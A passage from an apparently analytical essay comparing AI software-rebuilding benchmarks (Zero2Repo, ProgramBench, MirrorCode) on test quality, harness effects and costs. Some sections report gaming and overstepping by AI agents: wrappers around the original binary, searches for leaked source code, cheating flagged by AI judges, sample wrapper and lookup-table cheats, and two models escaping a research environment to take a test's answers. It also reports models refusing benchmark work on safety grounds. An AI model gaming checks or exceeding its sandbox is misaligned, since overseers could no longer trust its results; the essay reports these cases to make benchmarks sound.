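| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Code | 10 | 99.3% | 9 | 99.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Codex | 9 | 91.2% | 6 | 93.9% |

The difference almost disappears for the three stronger models. Astra completed four projects in Codex that it didn't complete in OpenCode, but its OpenCode rebuilds failed only 15 of those projects' 1,559 tests. GPT-6 Sol also completed more projects in Codex, but its average pass rate was higher in OpenCode because two of its Codex rebuilds failed more than half of their tests.

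A difference of three projects could also be chance. Astra's results differed between harnesses on five projects, and it did better with Codex on four and with OpenCode on one. If the harnesses were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur three times in eight. Opus and Sol each had different results on three projects and did better with the same harness on all three, which would happen by chance one time in four.

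Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison mixes the effect of the harness with ordinary variation between runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, separated the two by repeating runs with nothing changed. They tested seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness typically changed 13 percent of outcomes, and so did rerunning the same harness. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 36 or 37 of these tasks in Claude Code and 38 in OpenCode, so its large advantage in OpenCode on Zero2Repo may well be luck.

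Some harness effects are real, though. Liu and Han found that on a larger set of tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it did not continue responses that had been cut off. With another model, OpenCode did best. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested three models on long AI research tasks, found that the models ranked in the same order in every harness. The harness mainly affected how much results varied between runs.

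### Near misses and missing submissions

The 18 combinations made 306 attempts in all, of which 134 were full passes and 172 were failures. The failures fall into two very different groups:

| Outcome of the failed attempt | Number |
|---|---|
| Graded, passed at least 99% of tests | 23 |
| Graded, passed 95% to under 99% | 57 |
| Graded, passed 90% to under 95% | 15 |
| Graded, passed under 90% | 26 |
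| Reached the two-hour limit | 28 |
| Ended without submitting | 19 |
| Stopped at a token limit | 3 |
| Grading interrupted | 1 |

Of the 121 failed attempts that received a complete grade, 95 passed at least 90 percent of their tests, and several failed only one. On prosecheck, a tool that detects certain patterns in prose, Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode passed 387 of 388 tests and got a zero. The failed test might cover a serious fault or an obscure detail, but outsiders cannot tell which because Yang and colleagues have not released results for individual tests.

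These results would also help find unclear requirements. On ymlcodec, which rebuilds a library for the YAML data format, GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in both harnesses each passed 505 of 507 tests. If all three failed the same two tests, a sentence in the documents may be easy to misread, though not impossible to follow, since three other combinations of model and harness passed the full suite.

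Web applications show a similar gap between mostly working and fully working software. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) had nine models build 17 web products through a long series of feature requests. The three best models passed up to 98 percent of the test plans, but at most 65 percent of their finished products passed every plan.

The other 51 failed attempts on Zero2Repo never received a complete grade. They came from only eight of the 18 combinations, and Qwen3.8 Max, Step 5 Preview and Hy4 Preview account for 33 of them. Qwen fully passed all six projects it submitted. Of the other eleven, it ran out of time on ten and ended one without submitting. Its score of 6 out of 17 therefore reflects how slowly it worked, or how slowly its provider served it, much more than the quality of its code.

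A nearly perfect program can therefore score zero, the same as no submission at all. Yang and colleagues note that reinforcement learning with this score would punish both equally.

The only project that no agent completed is a rebuild of INSLIB, a C library for navigation filters, which estimate position and motion from imperfect sensor readings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 in OpenCode came closest, passing 316 of 320 tests, and the weakest graded attempt passed 151. Several strong models came close, which suggests that the task is possible, but no full pass confirms that the documents are sufficient. The reference version passes, but it was written with access to the original code.

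### A small set and single runs

Each of the 17 projects is worth almost six percentage points, so one failed test can change the overall score by that much. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the same agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and each agent's score still varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs. Zero2Repo has far fewer tasks and only one run per task, so its scores are probably much less stable.

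A few extra runs might not be enough to rank similar agents. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of model and harness 52 times each on one machine-learning task. They estimated that telling the harnesses apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Their task has a continuous score and differs considerably from rebuilding a library, so this estimate would not apply directly to Zero2Repo. But the difference between 15 and 14 full passes on Zero2Repo is too small to show which combination is better.

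The tasks are also mostly in Python. Nine use it, one of them together with JavaScript. Two each use TypeScript, Go and C, and one each uses C++ and Zig. The C score, for example, depends entirely on the navigation filter and an audio compression tool, so it is weak evidence about C in general. Yang and colleagues expect scores on the eleven well-known projects to be higher than they would be on unfamiliar ones. They left out Claude Fable 5.1 because it sometimes refused on safety grounds to continue while they were creating the tasks.

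The Zero2Repo team plans to expand the set to between 30 and 50 tasks and repeat the runs. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) have already released a larger benchmark, *NL2Repo-Pro*, with 150 tasks in five languages, based on libraries with a median of 74,000 lines. They specify each library feature by feature, and argue that a single verdict on the whole task doesn't show how much of the rebuilt library works, while a test pass rate can overstate it.

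## ProgramBench: rebuilding programs that can be run but not read

Zero2Repo gives the agent a document describing what the software must do, but in ProgramBench the agent has to find out much of this for itself. Yang and colleagues, a separate team at Meta, Stanford and Harvard, give it a working copy of the program and the manual, but not the source code or the tests. The agent chooses the programming language and how to organize the code.

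### A working program as the specification

All 200 programs run from the command line. They include small utilities, the database SQLite, and FFmpeg, which converts audio and video. The shortest original has 212 lines of code, the median has 8,635, and the longest has about 2.7 million. Nearly all are in Rust, Go, C or C++. Programmers normally compile code in these languages into a binary, a file of machine instructions that a computer can run but people can hardly read. The team also sets each binary's permissions so that the agent can run the file but not open it, which rules out tools that turn machine instructions back into readable code.

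Suppose `slugify` were part of a compiled program, and the manual said only that the command `slug` prints a title in the form used in web addresses. The agent could learn more by trying it:

```text
$ ./executable slug "  Old   Code "
old-code
$ ./executable slug "What's New?"
what's-new?
```

This program keeps the apostrophe and question mark in a web address, though many programmers would remove them. The rebuild has to keep them too, so an agent that never tries a title with punctuation will probably get it wrong, however well it writes code. In *Benchtalks #2* (2026), part of an interview series by Snorkel AI, lead author John Yang says the benchmark therefore tests curiosity as well as programming.

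The agent has up to six hours and 1,000 steps, and must submit its source code and a build script. Before grading, the harness deletes any copy of the original binary, because some agents in early trials submitted a thin wrapper around it.

The agent has no internet access, so it can't download packages. This probably makes some tasks much harder, because the median original program needs ten other pieces of software to run, and the agent may have to write its own replacements for some of them.

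### How an agent writes the tests

Another agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the mini-SWE-agent harness, does most of the work of creating a task. It compiles the original program, writes the tests and removes details of the source code from the documentation. Each step can cost at most $3.

The test-writing agent can read the source code, the documentation and the project's existing tests. It runs the program on many inputs and records the printed text, any files the program creates, and the exit code, a number that signals success or failure. It then turns these observations into tests, and adds any suitable tests the project already has. A test for the program above could look like this:

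```python
import subprocess

def test_keeps_punctuation():
    result = subprocess.run(
        ["./executable", "slug", "What's New?"],
        capture_output=True, text=True)
    assert result.returncode == 0
    assert result.stdout == "what's-new?\n"
```

The test only runs the finished program, so it works for a rebuild in any language.

While writing tests, the agent measures line coverage, the share of the original program's source lines that the tests run. It then writes more tests to reach the lines it missed. But a test can run a line without checking whether the result is right. For example, a program that printed nothing would pass the test above if the test's last line were removed.

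An automatic check flags weak tests like this, along with tests that search the output for a very short piece of text or accept any of several answers, and the agent has to revise them. To measure the check's effect, the team ran the tests on a dummy program that was obviously wrong. The dummy passed an average of 18.5 percent of a task's tests without the check and 3.7 percent with it. The team then deleted every remaining test that the dummy passed and every test that the original program did not pass reliably. This left 248,853 tests across the 200 tasks.

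### Coverage beside the developers' own tests

On a sample of 100 projects, the generated tests ran an average of 79.7 percent of the source lines, and the developers' own tests ran 56.8 percent. This comparison somewhat favors the generated tests, because most of the projects have no dedicated tests of the whole program, only tests of its parts.

The team also made a stricter comparison, using twelve projects whose developers do maintain tests of the whole program. The developers' tests had slightly higher coverage, averaging 66.1 percent. Yang and colleagues report an average of 62.2 percent for the generated tests, but their figures for the individual projects average 64.5 percent. The lower number appears to be a mistake. Averaging the projects gives 62.2 if one enters 25.9, the generated tests' lead on a database tool called atlas, instead of their actual coverage of 54.15 percent.

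The ProgramBench paper also states that the generated tests trail the developers' tests by more than ten percentage points in line coverage on only two of the twelve projects, but its figures show four. One of these is FFmpeg, where the generated tests run 46.7 percent of the lines and the developers' tests run 59.0 percent. On doxygen, which produces documentation from source code, the generated tests run only 13 percent of the lines. A rebuild of doxygen could therefore pass every generated test and still lack much of what the original does.

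### The results of May 2026

Yang and colleagues tested nine models, and none achieved a full pass on any task. They also counted the tasks on which a model passed at least 95 percent of the tests:

| Model | Tasks with at least 95% of tests passed | Calls to the model per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.0% | 93 | $3.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5% | 260 | $11.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 475 | $27.09 |
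| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 124 | $0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 94 | $1.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 89 | $0.33 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0% | 16 | $0.33 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0% | 18 | $0.04 |
| GPT 5 mini | 0% | 15 | $0.03 |

Claude Opus 4.7 reached 95 percent on six of the 200 tasks. Sonnet 4.6 reached it on fewer and cost seven times as much. The same tasks tended to be hard for all the models. They did relatively well on small tools such as fzf, which searches lists as the user types, and poorly on FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter.

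The large test suites make a full pass especially hard. If a rebuild had a 99.9 percent chance of passing each test, and the tests were independent, it would pass all 770 tests of the median task only 46 percent of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, so this figure is only a rough guide. But the agents could have built software that works even though no rebuild passed every test.

The agents also rarely used all the time they had. In 98.1 percent of the runs, the agent submitted its work voluntarily, and the team concludes that the limits did not hold the models back. In the median GPT 5.4 run, the model issued 17 commands and wrote nearly all of its code in one of them. In 39.5 percent of its runs, it never changed an existing file. Yang tells Snorkel AI that GPT models study the program thoroughly at the start and then write everything at once, while Claude models keep switching between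 studying and writing.

An agent that stops after 17 commands may be capable of more than its score suggests. If the harness had made it compare its rebuild with the original once more before submitting, the agent might have found many of the remaining errors. Epoch AI had much more success with similar tasks in MirrorCode.

### The first full pass and later models

About a week after the release, GPT-5.5 achieved the first full pass, raising the best score from zero to one task in 200. It rebuilt cmatrix, a program that fills the terminal with falling characters, entirely in Python, although the original uses another language. Cmatrix is one of the easiest tasks by the team's own measure, which depends on the original's length and number of dependencies.

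In the same interview, Yang guesses that a model will reach 80 percent in a year or a year and a half, which would be some time in 2027. Yang expects models to rebuild focused tools such as fzf and ripgrep, which searches text in files, well before FFmpeg, which must handle a huge number of audio and video formats.

AI developers have started to use ProgramBench in their evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, lists it both as a test of working with long contexts and as a test of teams of agents.

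A ProgramBench score reported for Claude Fable 5 could partly or entirely reflect the work of a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused some prompts in independent tests or passed them to Opus 4.8, and that this fallback rate was 100 percent on ProgramBench.

The wording of the task may be the cause. The instructions describe ProgramBench as "a reverse-engineering benchmark" and mention that the agent has a compiled binary. Anthropic blocks its models from searching compiled binaries for security weaknesses, because attackers do this more often than defenders. A safeguard could easily misclassify ProgramBench's task as this kind of search.

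### The code inside the rebuilds

The agents design the software themselves, so their code can show what kind of design they choose. Yang and colleagues compared the 207 rebuilds that passed at least 75 percent of their tests with the original programs. The median rebuild had 1,173 lines of code, and the median original had 3,068. Only 15 percent of the rebuilds were longer than the original, mostly on small tasks.

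The rebuilds also had far fewer files, with a median of three against 15, and usually kept them all in one folder. Their functions were fewer and longer. These are the figures for four of the models, with the median number of functions and the average length in lines:

| Model | Functions in the originals | Functions in the rebuilds | Length in the originals | Length in the rebuilds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
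| Claude Opus 4.7 | 133 | 39 | 25 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 182 | 44 | 24 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 10 | 26 | 42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 88 | 9 | 24 | 26 |

The originals differ from row to row because each model reached 75 percent on a different set of tasks.

The agents' code may be shorter for reasons other than simpler solutions. A rebuild in this group can fail up to a quarter of its tests, so some of the difference in length comes from missing features. The original may also have features that no test covers. Finally, the agents chose Python in 36 percent of all 1,800 runs, more than any other language, and Python programs tend to be shorter than equivalent programs in C or Rust.

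The small number of files is harder to explain this way. Putting a whole program in one or two files makes sense for an agent that writes everything at once and never has to come back to it, but it's usually a nuisance for people who have to maintain the program. Yang similarly told Snorkel AI that a model which reached 80 percent with single Python files would be impressive, but that "we can ask more out of the models."

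ProgramBench's tests don't measure any of this, or speed or memory use. A Python rebuild of a fast C program could be a hundred times slower and still get full marks, as long as it finished each test in time.

### What counted as cheating with internet access

The team first planned to allow internet access and penalize cheating afterward. They dropped this plan after the trial described in the introduction, in which nine AI judges flagged many of the three stronger models' runs. The judges flagged the fourth model, GPT 5 mini, on only 1 percent of its tasks. It made only about 15 calls per task in the main experiment, so it may have done too little to be flagged.

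A task counted as cheating when at least five of the nine judges found a violation. The judges were three copies each of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many of their disagreements were about actions that people could reasonably judge either way. For example, while rebuilding the program handlr, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the code of other libraries on its machine. Five judges called this cheating, while the other four saw nothing wrong because the code was not handlr's own.

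On another task, the same model downloaded the original program's public API documentation. Four of the nine judges objected, one fewer than needed to flag the task. The cheating rates therefore depend a lot on how cheating is defined, but many of Sonnet 4.6's runs would clearly count even under a lenient definition, since all nine judges flagged them.

Yang agrees that internet access would help with legitimate research, such as reading the definition of a programming language, but wants any improvement on ProgramBench to be beyond doubt. The agents therefore work offline, under conditions that few programmers would accept.

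### Commands that the manual leaves out

The test-writing agent can read the source code, so it may test something that the rebuilding agent has no reasonable way to discover. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 tasks for this problem and reported that no test used a command or option missing from the program's documentation.

*Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a forum post from May 2026, gives a counterexample. The tests for seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences, use two commands that are missing from the documentation given to the agent rebuilding it. According to the post, the agent that wrote the tests knew the commands were undocumented. The rebuilding agent can run seqtk as often as it likes, but it is very unlikely to guess that one of the commands is called `kfreq`.

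The example casts doubt on the team's check, though one faulty task out of 200 would matter little by itself. A single test of this kind is enough to prevent a full pass. Such a test also favors recall of seqtk's source code, because a model would not learn about `kfreq` from the manual and the program.

A reader's comment below the post also points out that the test suites list many tests that the original program fails, about 10 percent of the total in one case. The grader ignores those tests, but the failures suggest that the test-writing agent made a lot of mistakes.

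Another comment points out that nobody has measured how well human programmers would do. Without that comparison, a score of zero shows that the task is hard but not that models are worse at it than people. The post suggests giving important tests more weight and letting the agent see some test results while it works, as programmers normally can.

### Vetto's audit and its 50 new tasks

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, released in August 2026, makes a broader criticism, based on an audit of ProgramBench's published tasks. It reports duplicate tests, tasks that agents can exploit, and problems with fairness and with the agents' working environments. Vetto is a company that builds tasks of this kind, so it benefits if AI developers decide that the free ones are unreliable.

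These faults would distort scores in different ways. If thirty tests check the same help message, a rebuild gains or loses credit thirty times for that one message. Duplicates can therefore raise or lower a pass rate, but they don't affect full passes, because they add no new requirement. An unfair test barely changes the pass rate of a program with 770 tests, but it makes a full pass nearly impossible. Leaked source code would raise both the pass rate and the number of full passes.

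Yang and colleagues had already dealt with some leaks during development. They used to compile each program in the agent's container and then delete the source code, but they often missed hidden files and build leftovers, which agents found. They now compile the program elsewhere and copy only the binary into a clean container.

Vetto starts from the same basic method and adds more checks. Five models write the tests for each program in up to 15 attempts, and a later step removes tests that repeat each other. ProgramBench uses one model to write its tests, which limits them to the cases that model generates. This might also favor related models, if they tend to try the same inputs.

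Vetto also pairs "judge" agents with "doctor" agents. A judge inspects one part of the task, such as the build or the tests, and writes a report. If it finds a fault that looks repairable, a doctor makes a limited change and sends the task back to the same judge. Before the task is used, other agents look for weaknesses by trying to cheat. A person takes over when repeated repairs fail, and people make the final decision on each task. Human review seems wise, given how often ProgramBench's own AI judges disagreed.

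Vetto runs the resulting 50 new tasks with ProgramBench's standard harness settings. Because these are not corrected versions of the original 200 tasks, a model's score on them does not measure how much the faults affected its ProgramBench score. The new tasks may also differ in difficulty. Removing the duplicate and unfair tests from the original suites and regrading the same rebuilds would measure the effect more directly.

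## MirrorCode: rebuilds that run for days

Claude Opus 4.7 completed none of ProgramBench's 200 tasks. On MirrorCode, a benchmark built on the same idea, it succeeded 56 percent of the time, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI developed MirrorCode with METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and released it in June 2026. METR also funded the work. The two organizations had published early results in April as *MirrorCode: Evidence that AI can already do some weeks-long coding tasks*.

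Lead author Tom Adamczewski wanted tasks whose difficulty had almost no upper limit. Existing software suits this purpose because it ranges from tiny utilities such as `dirname`, which prints the folder part of a file path, to the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code. Adamczewski says in Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, recorded before the release, that models had already mastered many of the project's early tasks.

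### What the agent gets and what counts as a pass

The 25 programs include Unix utilities, programming language interpreters, and tools for bioinformatics, cryptography and compression. The agent starts with the same materials as in ProgramBench and also works offline. But it can see about two thirds of the tests and score its code on them any number of times, and it has to write the program in an assigned language.

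Epoch AI took tests from the original projects and from real-world data, and created others with the help of language models. Each program has hundreds to thousands of them. A test runs one command and compares everything the rebuild prints with what the original printed, including error messages. Suppose the `slug` command from the last section responds to an empty title like this:

```text
$ ./executable slug ""
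error: title is empty
```

A rebuild that prints `Error: title is empty`, with a capital letter, fails this test and, with it, the whole task.

During a long run, the record of commands and results eventually exceeds the amount of text the model can process at once. The harness then compacts the record, usually by replacing the older parts with a summary, and the agent continues.

In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 466*, Clark (2026) argues from these results that agents can work out how an unfamiliar program behaves purely by giving it inputs and observing the outputs, and might one day recreate much of the world's technology this way. "Purely" is an overstatement, since the agent also has the documentation and a large set of worked examples. MirrorCode shows what agents can do when somebody has specified the task very precisely, which is also how Adamczewski describes its purpose.

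### How the grader blocks wrappers and stored answers

An agent with a working copy of the original and most of the tests has two obvious ways to cheat. It could submit a wrapper around the original, as some agents did in ProgramBench's early trials, or a table of stored answers. In Python, the two might look like this:

```python
# A wrapper
import subprocess, sys
subprocess.run(["./original"] + sys.argv[1:])
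```

```python
# A table of stored answers
import sys
answers = {
    "Rebuilding Old Code": "rebuilding-old-code",
    "  Old   Code ": "old-code",
}
print(answers[sys.argv[1]])
```

A wrapper that runs the original program and a lookup table of stored answers would both pass the two visible tests in the agent's own sandbox. For grading, the harness copies the agent's code to a second sandbox without the original program, so the wrapper has nothing to run and fails every test. The table fails any hidden test whose title it doesn't contain.

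A third way to cheat would be to tamper with the grader, for example by making it report success regardless of the output. MirrorCode prevents this by recording what the rebuild prints and comparing it, outside the agent's sandbox, with the original's output.

The hidden tests protect full passes from memorized answers much better than they protect partial scores. They make up an average of 34 percent of the tests, so a program that stored the answers to every visible test could still pass around 66 percent of the total.

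Epoch AI also explicitly told agents to cheat to see whether they could, and none succeeded with the current harness. This is good evidence about the models it tried, but stronger models might succeed. In the same newsletter, Clark reports that two OpenAI models broke out of the company's research environment and took a security test's solutions from a Hugging Face database.

### Gotree and the estimate of 2 to 17 weeks

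Epoch AI's main example is gotree, a command-line toolkit for phylogenetic trees, the diagrams biologists use to show how species are related. The original has about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

Epoch AI says that Opus 4.7 solved the gotree task, but no rebuild has solved it under the benchmark's own rule. The best rebuilds passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing one that covers an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates in a tree. It seems fair to call these rebuilds near-perfect, and most gotree users would probably never notice the fault. But Epoch AI sometimes uses "reimplemented" and "solved" for rebuilds that don't meet the benchmark's rule.

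Opus 4.7 succeeded more than once. In the passage that Clark quotes, the benchmark's developers report that both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rebuilt gotree in several programming languages, for $100 to $400 each time.

The human estimate is much less certain than the agent's time and cost. Adamczewski said in the podcast that the time estimates for MirrorCode tasks in general "are guesses. We don't have data on this." One example was a program that converts CommonMark, a precisely defined version of the Markdown text format, into web pages. The original program also has about 16,000 lines, though in C, and Adamczewski's "extremely speculative" guess was that an experienced engineer would take multiple weeks to rebuild it.

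The range for gotree reflects this uncertainty. With a 40-hour working week, it runs from 80 to 680 hours, which would make the agent between 6 and 49 times as fast as a human programmer. Even 80 hours would be a substantial project. But the evidence for "weeks-long" is a judgment by experienced programmers, and timing a few engineers on gotree would give much better evidence.

The human in this comparison also has to match the original's output exactly, down to the wording of error messages. Much of the estimated time could go into details that an engineer writing a tree toolkit for actual use would be free to decide differently. The estimate may therefore overstate the time needed to write useful software with 40 commands.

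### Which programs the models completed

In June, GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 44 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 32 percent, compared with 56 percent for Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent and could complete only simple programs, such as a calendar utility.

Across all models and runs, 17 of the 25 programs (68 percent) had at least one perfect rebuild. This is higher than any single model's score because a program counts if any model rebuilt it perfectly in any language. Four more programs had a rebuild that passed over 99 percent of the tests. No rebuild of the remaining four reached 99 percent.

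Success depended heavily on program size, which Epoch AI classes as small, medium or large. Every model could reliably rebuild small programs such as uuid, which generates identification codes. Ten of the 25 programs are small, so at least seven of the 17 with a perfect rebuild were medium or large.

The reports disagree about the largest programs. According to The Decoder, no model completed any large task, but Clark quotes the developers as saying that Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt pkl, Apple's language for writing configuration files, which is much larger than gotree. Both statements would be true if the pkl rebuild, like the gotree one, narrowly missed a full pass. They would also both be true if pkl counts as a medium program, but that seems unlikely because Adamczewski gave it as an example of the largest programs in the set.

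The number of lines in the original program is only a rough guide to the amount of work. Clark lists pkl at 61,000 lines in total and qsv_select at 87,000, but qsv_select only selects and reorders the columns of a table. Judging by its name, it is probably one command from a larger toolkit, and if so, most of those lines are irrelevant to the task. Counts also vary for the same program, and Adamczewski put pkl at roughly 100,000 lines.

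The models struggled most with ruff, which checks Python code for mistakes and reformats it. They also did poorly on giac_subset, part of a mathematics package, and on mailauth, which checks whether an email really comes from its stated sender. The requirement for identical output probably makes some of these especially difficult. A mathematics program can print the same answer as `(x+1)^2` or as `x^2+2*x+1`, and a rebuild has to print the same form as the original. Ruff consists of many separate rules, each with its own exceptions and messages.

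Failed runs typically still passed at least 90 percent of the tests. This resembles the near misses in Zero2Repo, although 90 percent should be easier to reach when an agent can see most of the tests.

A reader commenting on *The Epoch Brief* argues that the results are less impressive than they look. The reader says that most of the programs are collections of standalone functions with little architecture, which agents can write one at a time, and that 56 percent is a poor result under such ideal conditions. That description fits gotree reasonably well, since its 40 commands average about 400 lines each, although they presumably share the code that reads and stores trees. It fits pkl much less well, because the features of a programming language have to work together. The reader is right that the easiest programs contribute a lot to the 56 percent.

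### What a larger budget adds

Epoch AI considers the size of the budget crucial. It says many software engineering benchmarks spend only $1 to $10 per task, even if the work would take a person weeks. In MirrorCode, a single run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

Epoch AI gives this run as an example of the budget and doesn't present it as a success. The run cost under $6 an hour, compared with about $18 an hour for the gotree run. The agent may have spent much of the time waiting for programs and tests to finish, or the model may have been slower or cheaper.

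Some evidence suggests that models finish more programs when given more tokens. In the early experiments, the best models could not complete the hardest tasks with several hundred million tokens, or even a billion, but they reliably completed nearly all the easier ones. Adamczewski guessed that with more tokens they would manage programs of up to about 100,000 lines, but was very uncertain.

The later results partly support this guess. For the June paper, Epoch AI used a budget of a billion tokens per attempt on the small and medium programs and a separate budget on the large ones, with no time limit. Opus 4.7 then rebuilt pkl perfectly or nearly so, while ruff and two other programs remained far from finished. But Adamczewski did not say which models had failed earlier, so the improvement on pkl could equally be due to a newer model or a larger budget. Separating these effects would require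 running one model on the same program with several budgets.

Some projects stop improving before their budgets run out. Adamczewski compares MirrorCode with an experiment at Anthropic in which the researcher Nicholas Carlini had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler. Adamczewski's impression is that Carlini stopped at around $20,000 because progress had stalled and attempts to make the compiled code run faster kept introducing bugs. A spending cap could also have been the reason.

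The cost of a successful rebuild can rise or fall as models improve. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as the older GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Claude Opus 4.1.

### The leaderboard and its different settings

Epoch AI keeps a leaderboard for new models, but its scores are not comparable with the June results. The leaderboard leaves out the ten small programs, which no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Models must rebuild each of the other 15 in two languages, usually Go and Ada. Ada is much less widely used than Go, so models have seen far less code in it. The June paper used all six of the benchmark's languages for the small and medium programs.

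The leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Dropping the small programs lowers the scores, but the medium programs' budget is ten times as large, which should raise them. The time limit could affect the longest runs and would have ended the 19-day run before it was half finished.

Each model attempts all 30 tasks three times, and its score is the average share of attempts that fully pass. Three attempts give a more stable score than Zero2Repo's single run, but testing one model would cost about $23,000 if every attempt cost as much as Opus 4.7's gotree run.

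Two of the 15 programs come from a private set of three that Epoch AI has not released with the others, so AI developers cannot train on those tasks. Models may still have seen the original programs, but a screen for memorization suggests that the June results did not come mainly from recall.

### Why ProgramBench started at zero

MirrorCode and ProgramBench came out less than two months apart, and both tested Claude Opus 4.7. The model itself therefore can't explain why one benchmark reported many finished rebuilds and the other reported none. These are some of the differences:

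| | MirrorCode, June 2026 | ProgramBench, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests per program | Hundreds to thousands | 224 to 14,645 |
| Tests the agent can see | About 66% | None |
| Limits per run | 1 billion tokens for small and medium programs, no time limit | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
| Cost with Claude Opus 4.7 | $251 for gotree | $3.81 on average |
| Full passes by Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 0% |

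Program size explains only part of the gap. Ten of MirrorCode's 25 programs are small, which raises its average score. But ProgramBench also includes small programs, and at first no model completed any of them. Gotree, which Opus 4.7 rebuilt almost perfectly, is nearly twice as long as the median ProgramBench original. The two benchmarks also have similar numbers of tests per program.

Yang and colleagues found that agents on ProgramBench almost always submitted before reaching a limit, so the limits are probably not the main explanation, even though Opus 4.7's 14 hours on gotree would have exceeded ProgramBench's six-hour limit. Opus 4.7 never ran out of time on ProgramBench, though Claude Opus 4.6 did on 29 of the 200 tasks.

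How much of the budget the agents chose to use varied enormously. Opus 4.7 spent about 66 times as much on gotree as on the average ProgramBench task. Its median ProgramBench run had 157 commands. About 23 percent of its actions, or roughly 35 commands, went into studying the original program, though the grader would check the rebuilt program's behavior with hundreds of tests. Epoch AI can therefore be right that a large budget is necessary, and Yang and colleagues can be right that raising their limits would not have helped much, because an agent that thinks it has finished will not use the extra budget.

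Agents probably continue for longer in MirrorCode mainly because they can see the tests. If 40 tests still fail, for example, the agent can tell that the rebuild isn't finished and where to look next. Adamczewski similarly says that on precisely specified tasks, models can more or less track their progress. A ProgramBench agent could get the same information by running the original and its rebuild on many inputs and comparing the results, but it has to come up with this check and choose the inputs itself.

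In the closest experiment, from NL2Repo-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed six times as many libraries when it could see the tests. This is strong evidence that visible tests matter, although those agents had a written specification and no original program to consult.

Visible tests also show the agent what kinds of input the grader will use. A single example would have revealed `kfreq`, the undocumented seqtk command in ProgramBench's tests.

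Undiscoverable requirements like this could explain why some ProgramBench rebuilds don't pass every test, but they are unlikely to explain most cases. A good rebuild that failed only a few impossible tests would still pass 98 or 99 percent of the tests. Opus 4.7 reached at least 95 percent on only six ProgramBench tasks, so its rebuilds usually had many other faults.

Epoch AI says that its tasks contain enough information to be fair. The results prove this for the 17 programs with a perfect rebuild, but not for the other eight. The one remaining test for gotree, for example, could be a case that an agent has little chance of discovering.

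Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts, may also have contributed. Yang and colleagues used each developer's default settings, while Epoch AI uses high effort on its leaderboard where a model offers it. In *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*, co-author Lieret (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 had achieved ProgramBench's first full pass at the "high" and "xhigh" settings. One of the two runs used C and the other used Python. Lieret adds that GPT-5.5 did significantly better than Opus 4.7 at the same "xhigh" setting, so higher effort alone did not close the gap between the models.

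The programming language seems to matter little. MirrorCode assigns the language, and if that has any effect, it should make the tasks harder. When Yang and colleagues made agents use a different language from the original's, the two newest Claude Opus models did noticeably worse, while all three GPT models improved by 4.2 percentage points.

The teams also had different priorities when they chose their tasks. John Yang told BenchTalks that ProgramBench was meant to have enough tasks for meaningful statistics, because results from one-off demonstrations may not generalize. MirrorCode has 25 programs, so its team can spend much more on each attempt and check each task more closely, but each program accounts for four percentage points of the score.

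Yang and colleagues have tested the effects of the limits and the language. The visible tests look like the best explanation, but checking this still requires a direct comparison on the same programs, with and without the tests. Epoch AI has released its harness and 22 of the programs, so another group could turn off the command that scores the visible tests, remove the examples and see how many rebuilds Opus 4.7 still finishes.

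## Rebuilds outside benchmarks: JustHTML, vinext and chardet

In most of these benchmarks, the agent works without human help and the work ends once the tests have run. Between December 2025 and March 2026, developers released three projects in which a person directed agents in rebuilding existing software against existing tests. JustHTML parses web pages, vinext is a substitute for the web framework Next.js, and chardet 7 replaces earlier versions of the encoding detector chardet. In all three, the agents read at least some of earlier software's source code, so the results are weak evidence of what an agent can build from a specification alone. They are better evidence of what a person adds and what happens once other people use or inspect the result.

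### JustHTML and the shared HTML tests

An HTML parser turns the text of a web page into a tree of nested elements. Many pages contain mistakes such as `<b><p></b></i>`, which closes `<b>` while the `<p>` inside it is still open, then closes an `<i>` that was never opened. The HTML5 standard defines how a parser must handle such mistakes, so that every browser treats them alike. The developers of html5lib, a Python parser, started a collection of tests for these rules that can test parsers written in any programming language.

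In *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents*, Stenström (2025) explains that these tests were one reason to choose HTML, because an agent working unattended needs a way to measure its progress. Stenström used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot with several models and told the agent to keep working without stopping to ask questions.

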